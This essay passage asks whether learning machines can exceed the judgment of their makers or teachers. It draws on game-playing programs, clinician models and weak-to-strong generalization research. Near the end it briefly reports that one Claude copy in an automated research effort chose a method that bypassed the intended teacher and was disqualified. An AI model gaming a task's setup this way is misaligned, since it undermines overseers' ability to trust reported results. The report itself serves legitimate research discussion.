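Checking a large multiplication gives a better case for chance. Suppose somebody hands us two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, with 1,000 rows and columns each, and a third table *C* that he says is their matrix product. Doing the multiplication again by the schoolbook method takes a billion small multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut. We take a column *r* of random zeros and ones and see whether

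A(Br) = Cr

This takes about three million small multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, so after twenty random columns the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. With twenty fixed columns, some wrong tables would always pass, and anybody who knew the columns could construct one.

Even here, the information comes from comparing the two sides. The random column only decides which comparison we make. It also doesn't matter much whether the randomness is real. Finzi and colleagues point out that quicksort must run almost as fast with pseudorandom numbers as with true ones. If it ran noticeably slower, we could tell the two apart by timing it, but pseudorandom numbers are by definition ones that no quick test can tell from true ones. So Ashby could have used a short program and a key instead of a faulty vacuum tube.

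*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding point for a machine that learns by trial and error. In posterior sampling, the machine keeps a list of the ways the world might be, with a probability for each. Before each trial, it draws one at random according to those probabilities, does what would be best if that one were true, and then updates the probabilities based on the result. If it assigns an 80 per cent probability to one chess rule being better than another, it uses that rule in about 80 per cent of its games.

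In the proof, the draw has zero mutual information with the truth, given everything the machine has seen so far, as Bigelow said. All the information comes from the result of the trial. But the draw decides which trial the machine runs, and a machine that always used the rule it currently preferred might never discover that the other was better. Ashby's machine of 1952 also used chance to decide what to try, but after a loss it drew again as though it had learned nothing.

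## Do game-playing machines judge better than their makers once deep search is taken away?

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. It could also beat the engineers who built it, but Ashby would not have accepted that as an answer to his question, because Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second and so looked much further ahead than they could.

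It rated those positions by rules that people had written. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) says engines of this kind became superhuman, but were eventually limited by the chess mastery of the people who designed their rating formulas. Deeper search made up for this limit for a long time. According to *PAWN* (2026), engines kept using human-designed rules for another decade while their lead over human players kept growing.

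An experiment by Beal and Smith (1994) shows how little we can infer about a program's judgment from games it wins by searching. They had a chess program give positions random numbers instead of ratings. The program played at random when it looked only one move ahead, but it rapidly became stronger as it looked further ahead.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, this happens because the search favours positions with many available moves. Suppose the random numbers lie between 0 and 1. The highest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so a player with three moves can expect a best number of 0.75, and one with thirty moves 0.97. The search therefore tends to choose positions where its own side has many moves and the opponent has few. A side with many moves has usually kept its strong pieces, so this is a sensible way to play, though nobody programmed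 it.

To find out about judgment, we have to take the deep search away or give both players the same amount of it.

### TD-Gammon

Deep search is impractical in backgammon. The dice can fall in 21 combinations, and each allows about 20 legal moves, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by several hundred. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that had to rely on judgment instead. It used a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights, to estimate who was likely to win from a position. To choose a move, it rated the position that each legal move would produce and picked the best.

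The program learned entirely by self-play, changing its weights *w* after every move by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all the positions *k* from the start of the game to the present one, *t*. *Y* is the network's estimate, ∇*Y* is how much each weight affects that estimate, and α is a small number that keeps the changes gentle. The formula moves each estimate towards the next one, much as Samuel's checkers program did with its ratings, except that TD-Gammon didn't need a search to produce the later one.

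The number λ controls how much of the correction reaches earlier estimates. If λ is a half, each estimate gets half as much correction as the one after it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

TD-Gammon began with random weights and played so badly that some of its first games lasted thousands of moves, when people usually finish in 50 or 60. In one experiment, Tesauro gave the network only the positions of the pieces. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. When he added those features to the self-taught network, it became much better than Neurogammon. The strongest versions therefore still relied on human ideas, but they used them better than Neurogammon did.

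TD-Gammon 1.0 played 51 games against three of the world's best players and lost by a total of 13 points. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. That version also searched two plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one side. Good players can look at least that far ahead, so this seems to be within Ashby's limit.

The program didn't win these sessions. But Kit Woolsey, whom Tesauro describes as one of the world's top ten players, analysed dozens of its games and wrote that its "positional judgment is far better than mine". He thought people could still beat it by calculating in simpler technical positions. The program's advantage was therefore the reverse of Deep Blue's, and much closer to what Ashby had in mind.

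TD-Gammon also changed how experts opened the game. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played an opening 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one piece to where the opponent could hit it, hoping to build a strong point there if he missed. In 1992, Robertie published the program's analysis, which favoured separating the two back pieces instead. A few top players tried this and won tournaments, and Tesauro wrote that by 1995 the old play had virtually disappeared from competition.

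TD-Gammon analyzed positions by rollout, playing thousands of games from each one with different dice and comparing the results. A flaw in its play could have distorted these results, since the rollouts tested the program's judgment using its own play. Tesauro, who had an interest in the program's success, replied that rollouts had proved reliable even with mediocre programs. The tournament results are better evidence because people won those games against other people.

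Tesauro thought the dice had helped the program learn by forcing it into positions it would not otherwise have tried. Ashby had wanted to connect a noise source to his machine, and in backgammon the dice provide one. Pollack and Blair came even closer to Ashby's scheme in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, played it against a slightly altered copy, and changed the weights if the copy won. This was enough to produce a competitive player. Unlike Ashby's machine of 1952, their method made small changes and kept earlier gains.

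### How AlphaZero learns

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It had learned from records of human games and then from self-play. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the professionals watching. David Silver, who led the project, later said the program had calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play that move.

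AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, used no human games. It started from the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi, and a network with random weights. For each position, the network produces a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, used to suggest moves, and a value, which is an estimate of how the game will end.

The program then uses these in a search. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, and at each step it picks the move with the highest

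Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

*Q* is the average value of the positions the search has found so far beyond that move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how often the search has reached this position, *n* is how often it has tried this move, and *c* is a constant. The search tries a move with a high *P* early, but the second part of the formula shrinks with each try, so the search soon switches to other moves unless the positions beyond this one turn out well.

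Suppose the network gives a pawn move only a 10 per cent probability, but the search keeps finding good positions after it and spends 480 of its 800 trials, or 60 per cent, on that move. The search has then corrected the network's estimate. The program plays both sides of a whole game this way, choosing moves according to how often it tried them.

Training changes the weights so that the policy's probability for the pawn move in that position rises from 10 per cent towards 60, and the value estimate gets closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better moves to learn from. The designer doesn't have to know that the pawn move is good, or why.

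### Chess without search

After training, we can switch off the search and see how well the network plays alone. It can make the move its policy gives the highest probability, which requires running the network only once. Or it can rate every position it could reach in one move and choose the best, as TD-Gammon did. Neither method explicitly considers the opponent's reply, though the network may have learned to account for it.

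Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the formula gives him an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points is worth 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 is worth 91. Ratings depend on who played whom, so a 2300 from one group of players may not equal a 2300 from another.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. The programs included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works the same way.

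| Program | Policy only | Rating each next position | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16 | – | – | 2935 |

Search clearly adds a lot of strength. Leela without it would score about 7 per cent against Leela with it. The gap can be much larger when the search is deeper. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one engine's rating rose from 1,658 with the policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. By the rating formula, the first version would score about one point in 10,000 games against the second.

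Go shows the same pattern at a higher level. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. On the same scale, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 was rated 3,144 with search. Without search, AlphaGo Zero was therefore only a little weaker than a program that had beaten a professional.

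Ruoss and colleagues trained their own network, which has 270 million weights, to predict the judgments of Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. Unlike a network trained only on weak players' games, theirs learned nothing about which moves the people had chosen.

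On Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in 174 games of blitz, or fast chess, against human opponents. Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Against other programs, it was rated only 2299. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also sometimes made aimless moves instead of finishing a won game, so when its five best moves all looked more than 99 per cent certain to win, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

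Later networks have done somewhat better. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself while searching 600 positions per move. Without search, the new network reached 2347 on Ruoss and colleagues' scale, with about a thirtieth of the computing. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), another Leela network, also without search, won all five games against the researchers' own player, who was rated above 2100. Five games aren't many, but an evenly matched opponent would have had at most a 1 in 32 chance of winning them all.

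In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) worked with what they describe as the strongest network of this kind, which they deliberately call a master rather than a grandmaster. Online ratings are much higher than ordinary tournament ratings, and as of August 2026 nobody had tested any of these networks in slow, classical games. For comparison, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings, on a scale for engines, of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search.

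Master strength is enough to pass Ashby's test, unless the makers are masters themselves. These networks look less far ahead than he allowed, while their human opponents are free to calculate. Blitz leaves people little time to calculate, so the Lichess result mostly compares quick judgments. A classical game would be a harder test than Ashby's, because the network's judgment would have to beat a person's judgment combined with several hours of analysis.

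### Is strategy only a summary of analysis?

Bigelow also objected at the Macy conference that analysis and strategy are the same thing. He seems to have meant that a rule about bishops and pawns summarizes what we would find by working out enough lines of play. If so, he was largely right about where these networks got their judgment. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to predict the results of Stockfish's searches, and Leela's policy network learned to predict the results of Leela's own searches.

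Stockfish's history supports him too. For years it rated positions with a formula that people had written, and in 2020 its programmers adopted a small neural network. According to Ruoss and colleagues, such a network learns from the ratings of an earlier Stockfish that relied on human rules of thumb. The network therefore learned to predict what the earlier program would conclude by searching ahead with those rules. It was then used in the same general kind of search, and *PAWN* credits the change with making Stockfish the strongest engine again. This may be the closest thing we have to the comparison Ashby wanted between the makers' written rules and learned judgment, and the learned judgment was better even though it was derived from those rules.

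The random-number experiment takes Bigelow's point further, because its search produced a preference for mobility from numbers that had nothing to do with chess. In *An Answer*, Beal (1994) took this to mean that learning programs could start from "absolutely nothing" and make progress even in positions far from the end of a game.

TD-Gammon fits Bigelow's account less well. It learned without searching any deeper than its next move, and it corrected itself using the following position and the results of games. Bigelow could reply that a game played to the end is one long line of analysis, but then "analysis" would cover everything a machine can learn by playing. Ashby proposed to get better rules through that kind of learning, so Bigelow's objection would no longer count against him.

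Learning from analysis is also different from repeating it. The network solved 95.4 per cent of Ruoss and colleagues' test puzzles, though only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data. Players usually use "strategy" to mean a summary that works in positions nobody has analysed.

A network can sometimes judge a position correctly when a long search does not. In one computer championship, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. Monroe and Chalmers gave their network a position from the game, and it put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent and strongly favoured the only move that would hold the draw. Stockfish had examined 11 billion positions and rated its own side seven points ahead, and a lead of three points normally means a win more than 99 per cent of the time. It still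 showed a lead of more than three points for over 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. The attacker's advantage never disappears in any particular line of play, so a search can run for a very long time without revealing that the advantage is useless.

One could object that the network is still searching internally. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that Leela's networks have learned to represent good moves some way into the future. The Leela network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers, so it processes a position in 15 steps before giving its answer. That may be enough to look a few moves ahead along promising lines, which Ashby's condition allows, but hardly enough to work through thousands of positions one after another.

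A network that learns from searches also isn't ideally suited to playing without them. In Leela's networks, the middle layers sometimes find a winning sacrifice that the last layer replaces with a safer move. The network makes this mistake when it plays without a search, but a search usually corrects it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the full engine found the first move in 99 per cent of such "forgotten" puzzles when it could examine 2,048 positions.

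Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this by having a Leela network play itself without search, both in training and afterwards. Its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. So far, then, search has contributed far more to these networks than self-play without it. They also trained a version on puzzles alone. It improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games, which suggests that working out tactics and judging positions are different skills.

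Bigelow was mostly right about where the judgment came from, and Ashby was right that a machine could have better judgment than its designer without looking further ahead. The analysis took place before the game, on other positions, and the machine applied what it had learned from them. No designer has time to study 15 billion estimates, but one who could might also write better rules.

### What players have learned from the machines

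The networks' judgment may include more than human ideas applied more accurately. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a chess network with 270 million weights. They could detect these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's strength. The deeper layers may use ideas people don't have, or they may store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

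Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such ideas in AlphaZero and teach them to people. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to particular ways of choosing a move, and kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and human games seemed to lack it. For each pattern they kept, they chose positions that showed it clearly, together with AlphaZero's moves.

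Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of these positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The solutions came with no explanation in words, so the players had to work out for themselves what the moves had in common.

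In their 2025 journal paper, Schut and colleagues called the human study preliminary and a proof of concept. Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with this sort of puzzle. The test also treated AlphaZero's moves as correct, so it measured how well the players had learned to agree with AlphaZero, not whether they won more games afterwards.

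*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It uses a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves improved significantly after programs became superhuman. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier new moves.

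A program did the grading here too, so players who copied programs would score well. If programs are as much stronger than people as their results suggest, copying them is also a good way to win. But some of the improvement may come from memorising the openings that programs recommend, which helps only until the opponent departs from them.

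## Can a machine trained on human judgments surpass the people who made them?

In Ashby's comparison, a son who learned only from his father would end up no better than his father. TD-Gammon and AlphaZero avoided this limit by learning from the results of games. A machine that learns only from people's judgments has no results to correct it, so Ashby would have expected it to do no better than those people. But by 1970, psychologists had found that some formulas fitted only to experts' judgments outperformed those experts.

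### Formulas that beat the clinicians

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated how psychotic every patient seemed from their scores on its scales.

For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of the kind Shannon and Samuel used for board games:

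rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

The *x*'s are the patient's scores on 11 scales. Goldberg chose the weights *b* so that the formula matched the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He didn't use the diagnoses, so the weights weren't adjusted to predict which patients were really psychotic.

He then checked both the psychologists and their formulas against the diagnoses, using a correlation where 0 would mean the ratings were useless and 1 that they were perfect. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

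His explanation is that a clinician "has his days". He gets tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on Monday and on Friday. A formula always gives the same scores the same rating. It also loses any insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something special in combination. Which loss is greater depends on the terms of this equation:

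r(psychologist) = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

r(formula) = G Rₑ

*Rₑ* measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and *G* measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that sum. *Rₛ* measures how closely the psychologist sticks to his own formula, and *C* measures whether he is right when he departs from it.

For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *Rₑ* was 0.46, which multiply to give the formula's 0.31. He followed the formula imperfectly, with an *Rₛ* of 0.77, which lowers 0.31 to 0.24. His departures from it were slightly better than chance, with a *C* of 0.08, and added back about 0.05. In one group of 181 patients, *C* was 0.19, and there the psychologists beat their formulas.

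The improvement is small, and a formula based on the actual diagnoses did much better, at 0.44. But the improvement shows a gap in the father's lessons. Ashby assumed that a machine with the designer's rules would play about as well as the designer, but Goldberg's psychologists did worse than their own rules because they didn't always follow them.

### Random weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that formulas with random weights could also beat real judges. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) calls a weighted sum "improper" if nobody has optimized its weights. In one of its examples, graduate admissions, an equally weighted sum of applicants' test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their colleges had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students,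 compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgment.

Another of his formulas predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that it was right about 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy ones.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested random weights more thoroughly on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven, using 10,000 sets of random positive weights. They compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' job performance.

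| Correlation with later job ratings | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall judgment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for every candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same random weights for every candidate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights, fitted afterwards | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

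The figures for random weights are averages. A single random set of weights, applied to every candidate, beat the experts 76.8 per cent of the time at Company A and every time in the two samples from Company B. Changing the weights from one candidate to the next roughly halved the correlation. In two of the three samples, the experts did barely better than these changing weights.

These striking results still depended on people. The same psychologists made the seven ratings that went into the sums, and Yu and Kuncel allowed only positive weights, so every random formula already counted good leadership as an advantage. Samuel's checkers program, by contrast, had to discover by playing whether each of its terms was an advantage. Random weights work well once people have chosen the right things to measure and know which way each one counts. People also supplied the measure of success, which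 was the supervisor's opinion.

An expert should beat the formula when he knows something it leaves out. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go dancing on Friday, an expert who knows the man has a broken leg can correct it. Yu and Kuncel suggest that such cases are rare and that people think they see them more often than they occur. They cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, which pooled earlier studies using Goldberg's equation. It found that when experts depart from their own formulas, they usually add very little useful knowledge, and that experts lose accuracy both by weighting the evidence badly and by weighting it inconsistently.

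### When a majority helps

A formula smooths out one person's inconsistency. Averaging several people does the same and can also remove mistakes peculiar to each of them. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

So the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time, although none of the judges has learned anything. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, so voting makes the verdict less accurate. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this effect for juries in 1785.

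Real judges seldom make independent mistakes, because they have read the same books and learned from the same teachers. Suppose each judge is right 90 per cent of the time on two thirds of the questions, but only 30 per cent of the time on the other third because of a common misconception. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right only 72 per cent of the time. A huge crowd would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, scoring 67 per cent, which is worse than any one of its members.

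If most chess masters of the 1890s preferred knights to bishops, a machine that took a vote among them would choose knights every time. Goldberg's formulas have the same weakness, because a misconception that a psychologist applies consistently ends up in the weights.

Even so, pooling worked well for his psychologists. The average of all 29 ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical formula's 0.31. A formula fitted to the average scored only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* treats a simple average of judges as another of Dawes's improper formulas, and a sensible one when we know little about the judges.

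### Boosting

Voting depends on judges who happen to make different mistakes. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), Robert Schapire proved that a machine can produce such judges, using a method now called boosting. The machine first learns a rough rule, only slightly better than guessing. It then chooses examples so that this rule gets exactly half of them right, which forces the next rule to learn something different. It trains a third rule only on examples where the first two disagree, and takes the majority vote of all three.

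If each rule is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time on the examples it learned from, the majority is wrong at most

3ε² − 2ε³

of the time. Three rules that are wrong 40 per cent of the time therefore combine into one that is wrong 35.2 per cent of the time. The machine can treat the combination as a single rule and repeat the process. After five rounds, it has 243 rough rules and an error rate below 3 per cent.

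The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The machine must be able to find a rule that beats guessing however it chooses the examples, and the labels must be correct, because the machine uses them to tell which answers the first rule got wrong. If doctors label the examples and all make the same mistake, boosting gets closer and closer to the doctors' answers, including the mistake. Occasional random mistakes can also cause trouble, because the machine concentrates on examples that its earlier rules got wrong, and the doctors mislabelled some of those.

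### Models that outplay their sources

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text that people have written, which looks like pure imitation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tried the same kind of training with chess. They trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, drawn from a database of about a billion Lichess games. Each network learned to continue the written record of moves. The researchers didn't tell the networks the rules, show them the board or reward them for winning, and the networks didn't search through possible moves.

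The networks' strength depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a network picks each move as often as it predicts the players in its data would. Lower temperatures favour the likelier moves, and close to zero the network always picks the most likely one. Suppose that 40 per cent of weak players find the right move in some position, while the rest divide equally among four blunders. At temperature 1, the network plays the right move 40 per cent of the time, but near zero it always plays that move, as if the players had put the choice to a vote.

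Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its sources if they all contribute equally to every position, because it plays like an average of them, and an average can't exceed its highest member. But at a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95 per cent against one rated 1000.

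Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Averaged over all moves, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points, but in some positions it raised it by more than five. This is consistent with the network avoiding serious blunders that players make at different moments.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes many random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't differ from a 2000-rated one in the same way. Moves in the higher-rated games were also less varied, so a vote had less to correct. The researchers say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

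Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways an imitator can surpass its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then trained language models on paragraphs by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. When each expert knew a random 20 per cent and got the rest wrong, a model trained on paragraphs by 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

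Experts who are each right only 20 per cent of the time can still pick the right answer by vote when there are many possible wrong answers, as there were here. If 80 out of 100 experts scatter their votes among 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets fewer than two votes on average, while the right answer gets 20. In a yes-or-no vote, the majority of these experts would usually be wrong.

Abreu and colleagues then gave each expert a specialty. If experts mostly write about what they know, the right answer will be the most common one on each topic, even when almost everyone outside the specialty would get it wrong. With enough experts, models got nearly everything right, although each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. This works only if the people who know a topic are also the ones who write most about it. A model that learned law from a forum where lawyers rarely post would learn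 whatever the other members believe.

In the hardest version, no expert knew the answer. A question might ask where a person's mother was born, when one expert knew who the mother was and another knew where that woman was born. A model answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. When it could write down the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

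These models contain more knowledge than any one of their sources, much as a library does. Abreu and colleagues point out that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills. The scheme therefore limits the machine to what follows from the combined knowledge of all its sources, which is far more than one person knows.

### Predicting people and imitating them

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators*, that even this understates what the training demands, because predicting what somebody will write can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook contains the line "8,051 = 83 × 97". The author only had to multiply, but a model that has read as far as the equals sign has to factor 8,051 to be sure of what comes next. Similarly, a scientist can report the result of an experiment after watching it happen, but a model that predicts the report has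 to work out the result beforehand.

So predicting text can benefit from more skill than its writers had. When Finzi and colleagues reversed their chess records, for instance, the networks learned a skill that writing the records hadn't required.

The argument shows what perfect prediction would require, but training may fall far short of that. A model that can't factor large numbers loses a little accuracy on the few lines that contain them, and it can improve more easily elsewhere. A model may also have a skill without displaying it. A perfect predictor of weak chess players would have to predict when they will overlook a winning move, and if asked to continue a weak player's game, it would overlook the move too. Getting the better move from the model requires changing what it is set up to produce.

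### Students and weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether poor teaching can bring out what a model already knows. They trained a small language model on a task and had it label new examples, many of them wrongly. A much larger model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and measured

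gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best − teacher)

where "best" is the score of the copy with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the copy 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of it.

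The student's extra ability came from its earlier training on a vast amount of text. The teacher's labels mostly showed it which task to do. Burns and colleagues note that this text included examples of people doing such tasks well, which may have made the experiment too easy. The student surpassed its teacher partly because it had also learned from people who did the tasks better than the teacher did.

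A student model with unlimited examples would eventually reproduce its teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Students with much weaker teachers often improved early in training, then got worse as they began to learn those mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the gap a student closed between its teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. When they also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, the largest student paired with the smallest teacher closed nearly 80 per cent of that gap on language tasks, up from about 25 per cent.

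Later work has gone some way towards explaining which mistakes a student copies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student that is right 60 per cent of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70 per cent of the time and end up at 75. It looks for the answer in how much the two know that the other doesn't. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple class of students, in which

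student's error = A + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

*A* is the error the student would still have with correct labels. A teacher's mistakes don't add to the student's error if they don't fit anything the student can represent, so a teacher with large mistakes of that kind may train a better student than a more accurate teacher would. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

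Goldberg's formulas fit this description. A weighted sum of 11 scores can't represent the errors a psychologist makes only on a bad day, so those errors dropped out. A consistent misreading of one scale stayed in because a weight can represent it. The sum also couldn't represent his occasional insights, which is why he sometimes beat it.

The student doesn't need a larger or more sophisticated network than its teacher to surpass it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training method as its teacher. With a limited number of examples, the student can't reproduce the teacher exactly. But more training can undo this kind of advantage. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that students with plenty of data first corrected their teacher's labels, but that training them for too long could make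 them worse again.

The teacher's blind spots are harder to overcome. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out random noise in the labels, but if the teacher cannot represent some feature of the task, the student discards that feature too, even though the student could have learned it. The teacher's deficiency then limits how well the student can do.

The choice of examples also matters. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of a teacher that has learned to tell cows from camels largely by the background, because most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In their analysis, if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the pictures it labels for the student, the student always surpasses the teacher given enough pictures. If the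 proportions differ, the student may fail to surpass the teacher no matter how many pictures it sees. Retraining the student on the answers it was most confident about helped considerably.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI find better methods. Two researchers spent seven days refining the most promising existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent after five more days of work. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on programming, but it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. On the mathematics problems, one copy had the student choose whichever answer came up most often. This usually worked, but Anthropic disqualified it because it bypassed the teacher.

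The copies of Claude could test every idea against a score that Anthropic had calculated from correct answers. Someone with only human judgments can't do that, and Li and Cai prove that this matters by constructing two situations in which the teachers give identical labels but the student should trust different teachers. No number of unlabelled examples can distinguish the two situations, because disagreements among teachers don't expose a mistake they all share. A limited number of correct answers can distinguish them. Goldberg's best formula scored 0.43, almost as high as the one based on actual diagnoses, but he could identify it among the 29 only because he had the diagnoses to check it against.

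## Does the result hold outside games?

Mathematics has an even better check than the diagnoses in Goldberg's study, because a computer can check step by step whether a proof follows from the axioms. A machine that does mathematics has no opponent to beat, but it can still learn whether it has succeeded without relying on anyone's opinion.

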